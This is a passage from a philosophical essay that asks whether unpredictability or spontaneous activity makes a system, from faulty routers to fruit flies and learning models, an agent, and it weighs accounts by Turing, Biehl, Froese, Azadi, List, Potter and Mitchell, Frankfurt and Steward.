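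The weather fits the refined view fairly well. Forecasters run many simulations from slightly different starting points and count how many end in rain, which gives probabilities good enough for planning a picnic. No comparable simulation would forecast the guests' conversation at the picnic, beyond a guess at its likely topics. People regard the guests as agents but not the clouds, as the view implies.

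If agency is the lack of a useful forecast, then whether a machine has agency depends on what the observer needs the forecast for. The owner of the faulty router may know that it restarts about ten times an hour. That helps the owner decide whether to buy a new router, but not when to start a video call. The experiment in which payment for correct predictions raised people's ratings of a robot's mind suggests that impressions of agency may well shift with the observer's purpose, but it would be odd if agency itself did.

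### Turing on surprise

The computer scientist Alan Turing came close to tying agency to unpredictability in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. He wrote that whether something strikes us as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. He added that we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in something if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if there seems to be little plan behind it. He then described an experiment in which a judge plays chess against a human and against a "paper machine", a person who works out each move by following written rules, and may find it hard to tell which is which.

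Turing's remark is about intelligence, and a thing can act without being intelligent. The remark also requires the appearance of a plan, which the argument above does not. Nobody can predict a burst of noise in detail, but it shows no sign of a plan, so on Turing's account it should tempt nobody to imagine intelligence. The remark also need not be a theory of what intelligence is, since it describes what tempts people to imagine it. It could be read as a theory on which intelligence depends partly on how observers respond, as some philosophers think colour does.

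Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) points out that watching a machine doesn't normally reveal whether it has a random element, because a machine whose choices depend on the digits of pi produces a similar effect. Suppose someone rebuilds the noisy router so that it sends an extra packet in every second for which the next digit of pi is odd. The digits begin 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, so in the first eight seconds the router sends extra packets in the first, second, fourth, fifth and sixth. As with pseudo-random delays, the traffic would look irregular although a short program could calculate all of it. Anyone who thinks that agency requires real chance inside the machine therefore can't tell by watching the packets whether the router meets that requirement.

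In the same paper Turing replied to the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. Machines often surprised him, he wrote, because he had calculated their behaviour hastily or not at all. He expected his critic to answer that such surprises reflect no credit on the machine. Elsewhere he wrote that if a learning machine did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he was inclined to say that it had originated something. He compared it to a pupil who does something the teacher never explicitly taught. The learning router might do this if it found a quick route that its designer had overlooked, but the noisy router does nothing of the kind.

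### Actions that no observer could foresee

In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) began a mathematical version of the idea by asking how there can be actions in a universe whose laws fix either everything that happens or the probabilities of what happens. Nothing in such a universe can make anything happen beyond what the laws produce, so he needed another way to separate actions from other events.

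Biehl starts from how people talk about agency. They attribute actions to parts of the world, such as an animal's body, whose workings they can't see or don't understand. People in antiquity often took lightning for a god's punishment. Now that people understand electricity, lightning seems no more special than a falling apple. Biehl believes a brain would seem just as ordinary to anyone who could follow all of its processes.

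This could make action relative to the observer, and Biehl allows for that. For his formal definition, however, he looks for events that no observer in the surroundings could have foreseen. The definition compares two possible histories of the universe. An entity acts between one moment and the next if there is another possible history in which

- an entity occupies the same place at the first moment,
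- everything outside that place is exactly the same at the first moment, and
- the two entities differ at the next moment.

Any observer in the surroundings is in the same state in both histories, so they can't tell which of the two things is about to happen.

Suppose a hidden counter triggers the timed router's status message. In one history the counter is about to reach its limit, and in another it has just restarted, but the cables and the people in the room are the same in both. A moment later the router sends a message in the first history and not in the second. By this definition, it has acted in both. Biehl notes that the definition could require the surroundings to match over a longer period. If that period included the last status message, the counter would have to be at the same value in both histories, and sending the message would no longer be an action.

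Random events cause a difficulty. If an event depends on nothing else in the universe, no observer can foresee it, and it would seem to be an action of the purest kind. Biehl doesn't want this result, because such an event doesn't come from anything in the entity either. He relies on the definition of an entity to exclude it. In his proposal, an entity is a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. To test a pattern x, one divides it into parts and compares the probability of the whole with the product of the probabilities of the parts:

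log₂ [ p(x) / ( p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … ) ]

The pattern is an entity if the result is above zero for every way of dividing it. Suppose a pattern has two parts, each of which occurs half the time. If they always occur together, the whole has a probability of ½, so the ratio is ½ divided by ¼, or 2, and its logarithm is one bit. If they are independent, the whole has a probability of ¼, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. A burst of noise independent of everything else in the noisy router would therefore not be part of the same entity, and the router would not have performed it.

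So even a definition based on unforeseeable events needs a further condition to exclude mere chance. The definition also covers less than the router's owner has in mind. Biehl treats the pursuit of goals separately and leaves it undefined, so his actions belong to the lowest grade of agency, doing something. The faulty router's restarts may not qualify even for that grade. The heat that causes them also warms the casing and the air around it, so two histories with exactly the same surroundings would seldom differ in whether a restart was about to happen.

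### Predictable agents and the tornado

Some people regard a thing as an agent while knowing exactly how it works, which would be impossible if agency were a failure to predict. For example, a programmer who has written a simulated robot that hunts for virtual food can predict that it will find the food and eat it, and he may still say that it has a limited kind of agency. A defender of the unpredictability view can reply that programmers seldom think of their own code as having a capacity to act, even when they have written some of its requirements as goals, and that "agent" is a convenient description for people who can't follow the details. But this programmer can follow the details and still finds the description useful, because he can use it to predict where the robot will go if he moves the food.

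The fighting game example also supports the view less than it seems to. An expert who tells a beginner that he plays like a robot has noticed that the beginner's moves are bad as well as predictable. If the beginner had reliably chosen strong moves for reasons the expert could follow, the expert would more likely have praised him. A bad player still chooses his moves, so the example shows at most that predictability can make someone seem less intelligent.

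Tying agency to unpredictability has a strange consequence for people who know themselves well. A woman who knows she will unplug the router tonight would have less agency in her own eyes than a woman who has no idea what she will do. A defender might accept this, since people do sometimes feel that their habitual reactions are mechanical. But the first woman can predict what she will do because she controls it. Unlike a forecast of someone else's behaviour, her conclusion that she will unplug the router helps to bring it about, and if she had concluded the opposite, that would probably have come true instead.

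Some critics accept that ignorance has something to do with the impression of agency but think the view is about the wrong kind of ignorance. People can't predict a coin toss, but they understand why they can't, and perhaps they see agents only where they don't understand what is going on. Or people may have the impression only when their predictions are clearly better than chance but occasionally go badly wrong. Either idea might improve premise 1, but they don't help with premise 3, because both are about when people have the impression.

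Suppose a driver is trying to escape a tornado, and each time she changes direction it turns towards her. She keeps failing to predict where it will go, and it seems to be after her. The view in question attributes this impression to her failed predictions, but a tornado that moved at random wouldn't keep following her. With four equally likely directions at every turn, it would match her direction five times in a row in only one case out of 1,024. Repeated pursuit is therefore evidence that something connects its path with hers. It also lets her predict accurately that the tornado will go wherever she goes. By this stage, the impression of agency rests on a regularity in the tornado's behaviour.

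A tornado could follow a car without having a purpose. The car might disturb the air and draw the tornado along without the driver's knowledge, and then the only agent would be the driver. One can fairly object that this mechanism is wildly improbable and that the example relies on supposing it exists. But there are ordinary examples of one thing following another, such as iron filings following a magnet, a bumper sticker following a car, and a dog following its owner. Most people would credit only the dog with a purpose, perhaps because it uses its own energy to keep up. Unpredictability can't set the dog apart, since all three are easy to predict.

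### When the technician arrives

On this view, the faulty router is an agent for its owner before the technician's visit, but not for the technician, who can predict the restarts. Once the technician explains the fault, the router stops being an agent for the owner too, although it goes on restarting as before. If the owner later forgets the explanation, the router becomes an agent for the owner again.

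If agency is always relative to an observer, the same machine can be an agent for one person and not for another without contradiction, just as a word can be familiar to one reader and strange to another. But then an owner who says that the router has a mind of its own does not disagree with a technician who says that it is overheating, since each has correctly reported how well they can predict it. An owner who learns about the heat would normally say that it was only the heat all along, and so take back the earlier remark. If agency is relative to what someone knows at the time, the owner has no reason to take the remark back, because it was true when the owner made it.

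If a machine counts as an agent because an observer cannot predict it, its agency does not explain anything it does. Suppose a router restarts when it overheats, and its owner does not know why. The heat explains the restarts. The owner's ignorance explains why they are surprising, but the router would restart just as often if the owner knew everything about it. A capacity to act ought to make some difference to what a thing does. Unpredictability is more plausible as an explanation of why people call things agents, which is close to the conjecture that people project their own surprise onto whatever causes it.

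### Irruption theory

The other defence of the owner is that an agent would be unpredictable even to an outsider who knew everything that measurement could reveal. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami defend a version of this claim for living things in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*.

They worry that goals may have no effect on behaviour. Sid may climb a hill because he wants to, but if a process in his brain is a sufficient cause of his climbing, his wanting to climb seems to contribute nothing further. They therefore propose a test for theories of behaviour, the participation criterion. It requires that measurement could in principle distinguish behaviour directed at an end from behaviour that isn't, and that physiology doesn't already explain the difference in its own terms.

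Froese and colleagues apply the criterion to two theories, and both fail. One identifies an organism's goal with a general tendency of physical systems to produce entropy as fast as possible. The other, Terrence Deacon's "autogen" model, describes two chemical processes that each stop the other from running down. In both theories, physics or chemistry accounts for everything that happens, so the goal itself makes no difference.

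Irruption theory rests on three axioms:

1. An agent's motivations, as such, make a difference to the material basis of its behaviour.
2. It is impossible to measure how they do so.
3. The material basis does not fully determine the behaviour.

If a goal changes what happens in the body, and no measurement can trace the change back to the goal, a physiologist will find events that look like noise and that physiology can't fully predict. Froese and colleagues call these events irruptions. They suppose that irruptions most likely begin at very small scales, and that living things amplify them and are organized to respond to them in ways that suit their own ends. To make room for this in physics, they point out that on some interpretations of quantum mechanics the previous state of the universe doesn't determine the result of a measurement.

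They predict that an organism will produce entropy faster when its behaviour is directed at a goal. Entropy here is the physicist's measure of disorder, which living bodies produce as they use energy. It differs from the bits of uncertainty in a series of packets. The timed router produces entropy by giving off heat all day, but its messages remain perfectly predictable. Producing entropy faster would therefore not by itself show that an organism had become less predictable.

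The paper reports no experiment. Froese and colleagues argue that the prediction fits existing research linking fluctuations in the brain to how people and animals behave during tasks, and they describe the thermodynamic part as speculative. They acknowledge that testing would be difficult because an organism's movement, perception and metabolism all contribute to the entropy it produces. Even if unpredictability clearly rose during purposeful behaviour, the brain might be varying more for ordinary physiological reasons that researchers haven't yet found, and an observer who lacked that information couldn't distinguish this from an irruption.

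A machine could show the predicted pattern too. Suppose an engineer changes the learning router so that it tries random routes more often when deliveries slow down. It then becomes less predictable just when it has most to gain from finding a new route. Its measured unpredictability would rise with the pursuit of a goal, yet the program and the noise source would explain all of it. Froese and colleagues would have no reason to count this as an irruption. Measuring unpredictability is therefore not enough to identify an irruption, and a researcher would also have to show that no physical explanation remained to be found.

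The main motivation for the theory is the participation criterion, which one can reject. Someone who thinks that Sid's wish to climb is a state of his brain described in other terms can say that the wish makes a difference because the brain state does. Froese and colleagues answer that the brain state then accounts for the whole effect, which makes the wish as such superfluous. This answer will persuade only those who already think the wish is something more than the brain state.

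Froese and colleagues quote Schurger and colleagues as saying that anyone who traces an action to a noisy trigger has to explain why the noise belongs to the agent. Froese and colleagues suggest that the agent's goals modulate the noise, though by their own second axiom nobody can observe how. A further problem is whether chance could give an agent any control over what it does.

### The argument from undecidability

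Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, uses the theory of computation to argue that for every truly autonomous system there are questions about its future behaviour that no algorithm can answer. This kind of unpredictability can arise without randomness.

The argument relies on Turing's 1936 proof that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case after a finite time. If a program H could always predict this, one could write another program that runs H on its own code, then stops if H predicts that it will run forever and runs forever if H predicts that it will stop. H would be wrong about this program either way, so H can't exist.

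Azadi's argument has four steps:

1. A system is autonomous if it has internal states that its immediate input doesn't wholly determine, if it produces some of its actions from its own internal logic, and if it both reads from its environment and writes to it.
2. An autonomous system that can achieve arbitrary goals is Turing-complete, which means that it can carry out any computation that any computer can.
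3. For a Turing-complete system, some question about its future behaviour is undecidable.
4. Where such a question is undecidable, the system is computationally irreducible from some starting states, which means that nobody can find out what it will do much faster than by running it.

Step 3 is a standard result for ideal machines with unlimited memory. The other steps are less secure. The timed router seems to meet the definition in step 1, because it has a counter that no incoming packet sets, sends a message when the counter runs out, and both receives and sends packets. But it isn't Turing-complete, and an observer can predict its timed messages with a watch. Azadi's proof shows how to set up a system of this general kind to imitate a universal computer, with the environment serving as its memory, but it doesn't show that every system that meets the definition can do this. The argument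 therefore needs the condition about arbitrary goals, since imitating a universal computer is one of the goals that someone could set. With that condition, step 2 comes close to assuming its conclusion, and it is hard to think of an animal that would meet the definition.

Real machines also have limited memory. A router with ten bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. If it follows fixed rules and receives no input, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so watching it for that long would show whether it will ever restart. With a realistic amount of memory, this would take impractically long, but the question would still be decidable. Azadi's proof includes a lemma that the behaviour of finite machines is decidable, and the paper lists its frequent assumption of unlimited resources as a limitation. A finite agent could use unlimited memory in its environment,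 as it does in the proof, but then the undecidable question is about the agent and its environment together.

The move from undecidability to irreducibility in step 4 also has a gap. Azadi argues that a shortcut for predicting the system would let us decide an undecidable question. But a shortcut only lets us learn the system's state at a given future moment sooner than we would by running it. If a program eventually stops, we can confirm that with a shortcut or by simply running the program, but no number of forecasts can establish that a program will never stop.

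No process with a fixed rule can meet the paper's formal definition of irreducibility once it runs for long enough. The definition requires the length of the shortest program that computes the result from the starting point to be roughly equal to or greater than the number of steps the process takes. But the rule is itself such a program, and its length stays the same however long the process runs. The rule for Rule 30, the pattern of black and white cells, fits into a sentence, and the same rule generates both the tenth row and the millionth. The paper's informal definition, that no method is much faster than running the process, avoids this difficulty.

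An ideal machine's behaviour can be easy to predict even when some question about it is undecidable. A question is undecidable when no single method answers it for every starting state over an unlimited future. A computer with unlimited memory would be Turing-complete, but if it were running a program that prints the time once a minute, anyone could predict what it would print next. Azadi also holds that artificial intelligence systems can't have genuine agency, however complex they become. Since these systems run on computers of this kind, undecidability can't distinguish them from real agents. Azadi adds further conditions for genuine agency.

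### Choices that others can predict

Both theories have to deal with the fact that people are often easy to predict. List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that people can be predictable and still be just as free. On his account, a being has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and has intentional states that control what it does. An intentional agent acts towards goals on the basis of such states, which include beliefs and desires. List prefers not to drink alcohol and always orders something else at restaurants. Friends who know his preferences can predict his order, but he still chooses it. Free will on this definition includes the highest grade of agency, so that grade doesn't require unpredictability either.

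List argues that the condition about alternatives does not require an agent to be unpredictable, because whether an option is open depends on the level of description. A complete description of the cells in his brain might leave only one thing that could happen next, but a description in terms of his preferences and the menu leaves several options open. His reasons still make it very likely which of them he will take. Ordering wine can be open to him in this sense even if everyone at the table knows that he won't do it.

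The example refutes the claim that an agent's choices have to be unpredictable. It doesn't refute irruption theory, because List's neurons might fluctuate in ways nobody could predict while he orders his usual drink. It also doesn't refute the claim that some question about his indefinite future is undecidable. But both claims are compatible with the example only because they no longer concern what observers ordinarily try to predict. So they are of little use to the router's owner, who noticed restarts and knows nothing about fluctuations in the circuits or questions about what the router will do over an unlimited future.

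### From unpredictable to agent

Even if every real agent were unpredictable to every outsider, this would count against the owner's view, because the technician can predict the faulty router, which therefore would not be an agent. The plain and timed routers would not be agents either. It also would not follow that any of the remaining routers is an agent, just as the fact that every whale lives in water does not make a herring a whale. If radioactive decay sets the timing of the noisy router's extra packets, nobody can predict them, but this gives no reason to think that the router is pursuing anything.

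The same holds for undecidability. Rule 110, a relative of Rule 30, is Turing-complete, so some questions about what a row of black and white cells will eventually do are undecidable. Azadi uses Rule 110 as an example of irreducible computation and doesn't call it an agent. Yet the paper also presents undecidability as a principled way to tell autonomous systems from others, which would work only if non-autonomous systems lacked it. Froese and colleagues avoid this mistake because they hold that noise contributes to purposeful behaviour only in a system organized to respond to it in the right way.

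Unpredictability might still be evidence of agency without proving it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 1,000 devices are agents, that all 10 are unpredictable, and that 200 of the other 990 are too. Just under 5 per cent of the 210 unpredictable devices are then agents, compared with 1 per cent of all the devices. Learning that a device is unpredictable makes it almost five times as likely to be an agent, but still very unlikely to be one. The evidence is weaker the more often things that are not agents are unpredictable, and routers are unpredictable very often, because heat or a neighbour's old television can be enough to make them so.

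## When spontaneous activity is a system's own doing

A spontaneous output is not triggered by a current input, but it isn't necessarily something the system did. Hiccups are spontaneous in this sense and start inside the body, but people normally think of them as something that happens to them. A spontaneous output therefore needs some further feature to count as the system's own doing, even at the lowest grade of agency.

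One possible further requirement is that the cause of the activity lies inside the system. Another is that the system's past shapes the output. The most demanding is that the system controls the output and can adjust or withhold it as circumstances require. The noisy router meets the first requirement but not the second, because its extra packets have a cause inside it but don't depend on anything it did earlier. The timed router meets the second, because its counter runs on from one second to the next, but not the third, because it can't hold a message back when the line is busy.

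### Causes inside the system

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, argue that agents need some causal independence from their surroundings. If an observer could predict everything a system does from events outside it, those events would control the system. The plain router comes close to this, since its table never changes and incoming packets account for every outgoing one. Potter and Mitchell therefore make endogenous activity, which begins inside a system, one of eight criteria for saying that a system as a whole causes its actions. They treat each criterion as a matter of degree.

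Living things clearly have endogenous activity. Circuits called central pattern generators spontaneously produce rhythms that help drive walking, swimming and flying. In brain-imaging research that Potter and Mitchell cite, task-specific activity is typically only 1 or 2 per cent of the background activity in the areas involved. A signal from outside therefore reaches a brain that is already active, and its effect depends partly on what the brain is doing at the time.

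But the timed and noisy routers have endogenous activity too, and what counts as inside depends on where we draw the boundary. Suppose an engineer takes the noise source out of the noisy router and reconnects it with a metre of cable. The router still sends packets at random moments and processes the noise exactly as before. If an internal cause were enough to make the packets the router's own doing, moving the noise source outside would have ended that.

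A living cell's membrane is a less arbitrary boundary than a plastic casing, because it shields the cell from much of what happens outside and lets it do the work that keeps it alive. But hiccups also start inside a natural boundary, so starting there isn't enough to make an activity the system's own doing.

### Two measures of autonomy

Researchers who study artificial life have tried to measure how far a system determines its own future. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, tentatively proposed one such measure. Imagine two observers who both know the recent history of a system's surroundings, only one of whom also knows the system's last state. The measure is the difference between their uncertainties about what the system will do next. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes it as

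Aₘ = H(Vₜ | Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ) − H(Vₜ | Vₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁, …, Eₜ₋ₘ)

where H is entropy, V is the state of the system, E is the state of its surroundings, m is the number of past moments of the surroundings that the observers know, and the upright bar means "given". If the system has no input, E drops out and the formula becomes the mutual information between successive states, the number of bits that one state supplies about the next:

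A* = H(Vₜ) − H(Vₜ | Vₜ₋₁)

Three hypothetical routers have no input, and each is either on (sending) or off in any given second. Over a long record, each is on half the time, so its entropy H(Vₜ) is one bit.

A noisy router that tosses a fair coin every second scores 0, because knowing its last state still leaves 1 full bit of uncertainty about its next state. A timed router that alternates between on and off scores 1, because its last state removes all the uncertainty. The third router keeps its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Knowing its last state leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it scores 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53.

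Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, describes a measure based on a statistical idea of cause that began in economics. One series of measurements "Granger-causes" another if it improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. Seth's measure, G-autonomy, turns this round. It starts with predictions from the past of the surroundings and measures how much the system's own past improves them. For a single variable, the formula in Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, comes to

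G-autonomy = ln (variance of the errors without the system's own past ÷ variance of the errors with it)

If a router is on (1) half the time and off (0) half the time, the best guess without any record of its past is always ½, and the squared error is always 0.25. For the router that usually keeps its state, the best guess is 0.9 after a second on and 0.1 after a second off. This reduces the average squared error to 0.09, so the score is the natural logarithm of 0.25 ÷ 0.09, or about 1.02. For the alternating router, the error falls to zero, so the score has no upper limit.

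| Router without input | A* (bits) | G-autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy: on or off by a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps its state with probability 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.02 |
| Timed: alternates | 1 | No upper limit |

Both measures rank the timed router highest, though it only alternates. A high score therefore can't be sufficient for agency in any sense the router's owner would care about. The scores do capture something beyond the mere presence of an internal cause. In a model of predation, Seth found that evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy, so the measure can at least track a difference that matters for simulated animals.

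For a deterministic machine, the autonomy that Aₘ measures is a kind of unpredictability, if the measure uses the system's sensors in place of its surroundings. Albantakis points out that the last part of the formula is then zero. The score that remains is the uncertainty of an observer who sees everything the system senses but not its internal state. For a noisy machine, the formula subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the observer also knows the internal state, which is why the noisy router scores zero.

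### What the scores depend on

The same router can get very different scores depending on what an observer measures. Suppose the timed router sends a message every 30 seconds and the observer records only whether it sends one in each second. Knowing what happened in the last second barely helps predict the next, so A* is about 0.002 bits. An observer who can read the router's counter sees 30 equally common states, each of which determines the next, and A* rises to 4.9 bits. A router that is always off scores 0 because, although its last state predicts its next one perfectly, there was no uncertainty to remove.

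It can also be hard to tell whether the system or its surroundings cause the system's behaviour. Suppose a timer plug turns the router on and off in alternate seconds. Successive states of the router still share one bit, but the plug's last state already predicts the router's next one, so A₁ is correctly 0. If the router's own counter does the switching instead, and also turns a lamp on and off, the lamp's history predicts the router's next state just as well. A₁ is again 0, even though the router is now the cause.

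Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the surroundings when the system fully controls them, as the router does the lamp. They also define a causal version of the measure for cases where the system and its surroundings influence each other and the interactions are known. Such measures rely on intervention. If an experimenter forces the lamp on, the router carries on as before, but resetting the counter changes both the router and the lamp.

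Some cases remain unclear even then. Suppose a router switches its state when an incoming random bit is 1 and keeps it when the bit is 0. Neither the bit nor the router's last state provides any information about the next state by itself, but together they determine it. A₁ for the router is a full bit. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases one can't attribute the result to the system or to its surroundings alone.

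Bown and Martin (2012), in *Autonomy in Music-Generating Systems*, ask what it would take for music software to improvise autonomously with human players. They discuss a tape player, which is much like the timed router. It is unaffected by anyone playing along with it, and once an observer has heard the tape often enough, its past output perfectly predicts its future output. It would therefore count as highly autonomous on a simple measure of self-determination, but this conflicts with our intuitions.

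One remedy is to make some unpredictability a condition of autonomy, but this condition is very easy to meet. If the timed router skipped one message in ten at random, it would meet the condition without gaining any control over its messages. Bertschinger and colleagues suggest a stronger requirement, that adaptive systems can pursue different objectives in the same environment. Bown and Martin reply that a tape might hold an enormous variety of music, so even this requirement wouldn't guarantee that a fake autonomous system is more predictable than a real one.

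Their other remedy is to describe the tape player by what its operator changes: which tape is in it, whether it is playing, and how loudly. On this description, the tape player determines very little. Similarly, a driverless car looks autonomous from second to second because it brakes and turns without the passenger's input, but over a whole afternoon the destinations the passenger enters predict where it will be. An engineer also chose the interval at which the timed router sends messages, although the router sends each one without help.

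So a score means little until someone has justified the choice of variables and timescale. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, distinguish autonomy of behaviour from autonomy that concerns how a system is constituted, including whether it maintains itself. For behaviour, the measures show at best that a system's past matters to what it does next.

### Tortoises and fruit flies

In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots in Bristol and called them tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a switch that closed when its shell touched something, two motors, and a circuit with only two valves. In the dark, one motor kept turning the front wheel and the light sensor together, so the tortoise moved in loops and scanned the room. When the sensor picked up a moderate light, the steering stopped and the tortoise headed roughly towards the light.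 A very bright light made it turn away, and a collision made it push and turn until it was free.

Walter also designed the circuit to become less sensitive as the batteries ran down. The lamp in the tortoise's hutch, which normally repelled it at close range, then drew it in to recharge. In *An Imitation of Life* (1950), he wrote that the machines gave an eerie impression of purpose, independence and spontaneity.

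A tortoise's looping in the dark is spontaneous, and its path is hard to predict because small differences in where it starts, how its wheels grip and what it bumps into soon add up. The timed router is spontaneous too, but the tortoise also adjusts what it does. As it scans, it detects lights, which then change its course. An observer can check this by moving the lamp. The same lamp can have opposite effects at different times, depending on the state of the batteries. The circuit doesn't need a source of chance for any of this.

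Researchers know far less about what produces spontaneous behaviour in an animal. Alexander Maye, Björn Brembs and colleagues studied it in fruit flies in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007). They placed each fly inside a plain white drum, attached to a device that measured its attempts to turn left or right while it beat its wings. In one arrangement, the fly's efforts had no effect on what it saw. Its surroundings therefore stayed the same, so no change in them could explain why it turned when it did.

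The flies still made sudden turns, which came in clusters separated by long pauses. This pattern resembles the movements of some animals searching for food. The intervals between turns did not fit the distribution expected of events that occur at random at a constant average rate, like clicks from a Geiger counter. The researchers also found signs of nonlinear dynamics, in which small differences can grow. They concluded that the variability came from circuits in the fly's brain that initiate behaviour, and wasn't just noise in a machine that turns input into output.

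This is good evidence against the simple random models the researchers tested, but it doesn't rule out chance. The behaviour of the router that keeps its state with probability 0.9 wouldn't fit a fair-coin model either. Its runs of on and off last ten seconds on average, compared with two seconds for a coin tossed every second. Yet it is random at every step whether a run continues. A fly's brain could likewise combine chance with a structure that gives the results a pattern.

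The pattern also can't show that the fly controls its turns. A setup in which turning changes nothing is ideal for testing whether behaviour is spontaneous, but it gives the fly no chance to correct a bad turn. Evidence of control comes from experiments in which the fly's attempts to turn do rotate its surroundings. In these experiments, flies tend to keep a dark vertical stripe in front of them and to bring it back when it drifts.

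### Guidance

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a well-known account of this kind of control in *The Problem of Action* (1978). He argued that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is happening, whatever its earlier causes. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the pedals or the wheel, because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. He is still guiding the car, since he is ready to intervene if something goes wrong.

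On this account, hiccups aren't a person's own doing, even though they start inside the body, because the person can't control them. The noisy router can't control its packets either. Once the noise source gives the signal, nothing in the router could delay or cancel the packet. The timed router sends its messages regularly but never adjusts them. The learning router does adjust its behaviour, because slow deliveries change its table, which changes where it sends the next packets.

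Frankfurt pointed out that when a person's pupils widen in fading light, the movement serves a purpose, but a mechanism in the person guides it, not the person. A critic could likewise say that the learning router's update rule guides the packets and the router as a whole guides nothing. But it is hard to say how guidance by the router would differ from guidance by its mechanisms, since a router seems to have no point of view apart from them.

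Potter and Mitchell offer a test that doesn't depend on a point of view: a whole system causes its behaviour only if its parts depend on one another so closely that the behaviour can't be attributed to any one of them. When a bacterium swims towards food, a well-understood chain of molecules connects the receptor that detects the food to the flagellum that moves the cell. But the cell's metabolic state constantly alters how this chain works, so Potter and Mitchell deny that the chain alone causes the movement. By contrast, the timed router's counter doesn't need the rest of the router to work, and one could take it out and use it to ring a bell every 30 seconds. The learning router falls in between. Its table depends on its own earlier choices and the queues they encountered, but a technician could still identify the table as the part that determines what the router does.

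### Whether chance can give control

If guidance is what matters, it is unclear why chance should help. Suppose nothing in the noisy router or its surroundings settles whether it will send a packet in the next second. Then the router doesn't settle it either, and whatever happens is luck. The same reasoning seems to apply to people. If a woman's reasons, character and brain leave open whether she will tell the truth, and she tells it, that seems to be luck.

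In 2000 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen illustrated this with a thought experiment. Alice tells the truth when she could have lied. God then returns the universe to exactly the state it was in just before her choice and lets it run again, perhaps a thousand times. If her choice is undetermined, she will lie in some replays and tell the truth in others. Anyone who watched the results settle at, say, about half and half would probably conclude that the next one was a matter of chance. Alice is the same in every replay until she acts, so nothing about her explains why she lies in some and not in others.

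Defenders of irruption theory face this objection because they need events in the body that physics leaves open. So do other philosophers who think that agency is impossible in a deterministic world, such as Helen Steward. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that agents settle things, such as whether and when an arm will move, at the time of acting. If earlier events had settled everything, agents would have nothing left to settle. She counts many animals as agents, so her argument isn't only about human deliberation.

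Steward replies that the objection wrongly treats an action as the outcome of a chance event inside the agent. On her view, the animal itself settles what it does by acting, and no earlier event has to settle it. For a sensible person to have had an alternative, it is enough that she could have refrained from acting as she did. There need not have been any chance that she would suddenly do something absurd for no reason.

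Her reply removes one bad picture of choice, in which people wait to see what a die in their heads will show. It is less clear whether it answers van Inwagen, because a critic can grant that Alice settles the matter in every replay and still ask why she settles it differently from one replay to the next. Steward can answer that not every difference needs an explanation of that kind. But that answer also makes it hard to tell from outside whether an animal has settled something or an undetermined event has merely happened in it. With the noisy router, we have a positive reason to choose the second description, since the noise source explains everything there is to explain about the timing.

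Potter and Mitchell argue that quantum indeterminacy is necessary but not sufficient for causation by a whole organism, since many physical systems just change at random. But on their account, evolution and learning have given organisms structures that constrain which possibilities come about and favour those that help the organism persist.

Potter and Mitchell's main example is the neuron. Signals from other cells raise its electrical charge, and it fires only if enough of them arrive within a short time. Their exact timing often makes no difference, and many different sequences of input have the same result. Potter and Mitchell conclude that the effect depends on the broader pattern of input and not on its exact physical details. The neuron still fires if the details change but the pattern stays the same, though it may not if the pattern changes.

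A structure as simple as a threshold can make a router's output reliable even when all its input is random. Suppose the noise source produces 100 random bits a second, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the router sends a message if more than 30 of them are 1s. Nobody can predict any individual bit, but the router will fail to send its message in only about four of every 100,000 seconds.

A critic will point out that when the threshold in this example makes the result nearly certain, the randomness contributes almost nothing, and a pseudo-random generator would do just as well. When the threshold leaves the result uncertain, as a threshold of 50 would, chance decides it. Potter and Mitchell could answer that they need indeterminacy only to show that the smallest physical details don't already determine everything. But their argument that the neuron depends on the pattern would work equally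 well if physics were deterministic. The structure therefore seems to provide most of the control in their account, while the indeterminacy leaves more than one outcome possible.

Potter has since addressed the objection directly in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025). He defends a model of deliberation in which more than one action is physically possible for an agent, who has enough control to choose between them that the choice is neither predetermined nor a matter of luck. He separates several forms of the objection, some about a difference like the one between Alice's replays and others about the worry that the agent disappears from the explanation. An account of structure and constraint helps more with the disappearing agent, because it gives the organism a role, than with the replays, which all share the same structure.

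### An artificial agent that learns from chance

One can look at what a system does with chance events over time, which avoids the question of whether a single such event belongs to the agent. Projective simulation, a reinforcement learning model, is a simple example. A network links inputs to outputs, and the model chooses among the links at random, with probabilities that change according to results. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, uses this model to argue that a system needs control to be an agent and can get control only by learning.

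The simplest version plays a game in which an attacker steps left or right and the model has to step the same way to block it. The attacker shows an arrow before each step, but the model starts with no information about what the arrows mean. For each arrow, each of the two moves starts with a weight of 1, and the model chooses a move with probability equal to its share of the total weight. A successful block adds 1 to that move's weight for that arrow. After one success with an arrow, the model makes the right move with probability ⅔, and after nine, with probability 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

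Räz doesn't count the model's earliest outputs as actions, because the designers have fixed everything except the result of a random choice. After training, the output probabilities come from the model's own interactions with its environment, so they are neither chosen by the designers nor random. In that sense they are up to the model, and Räz counts its outputs as very rudimentary actions. This is a thin notion of agency, and the model doesn't represent reasons or intentions.

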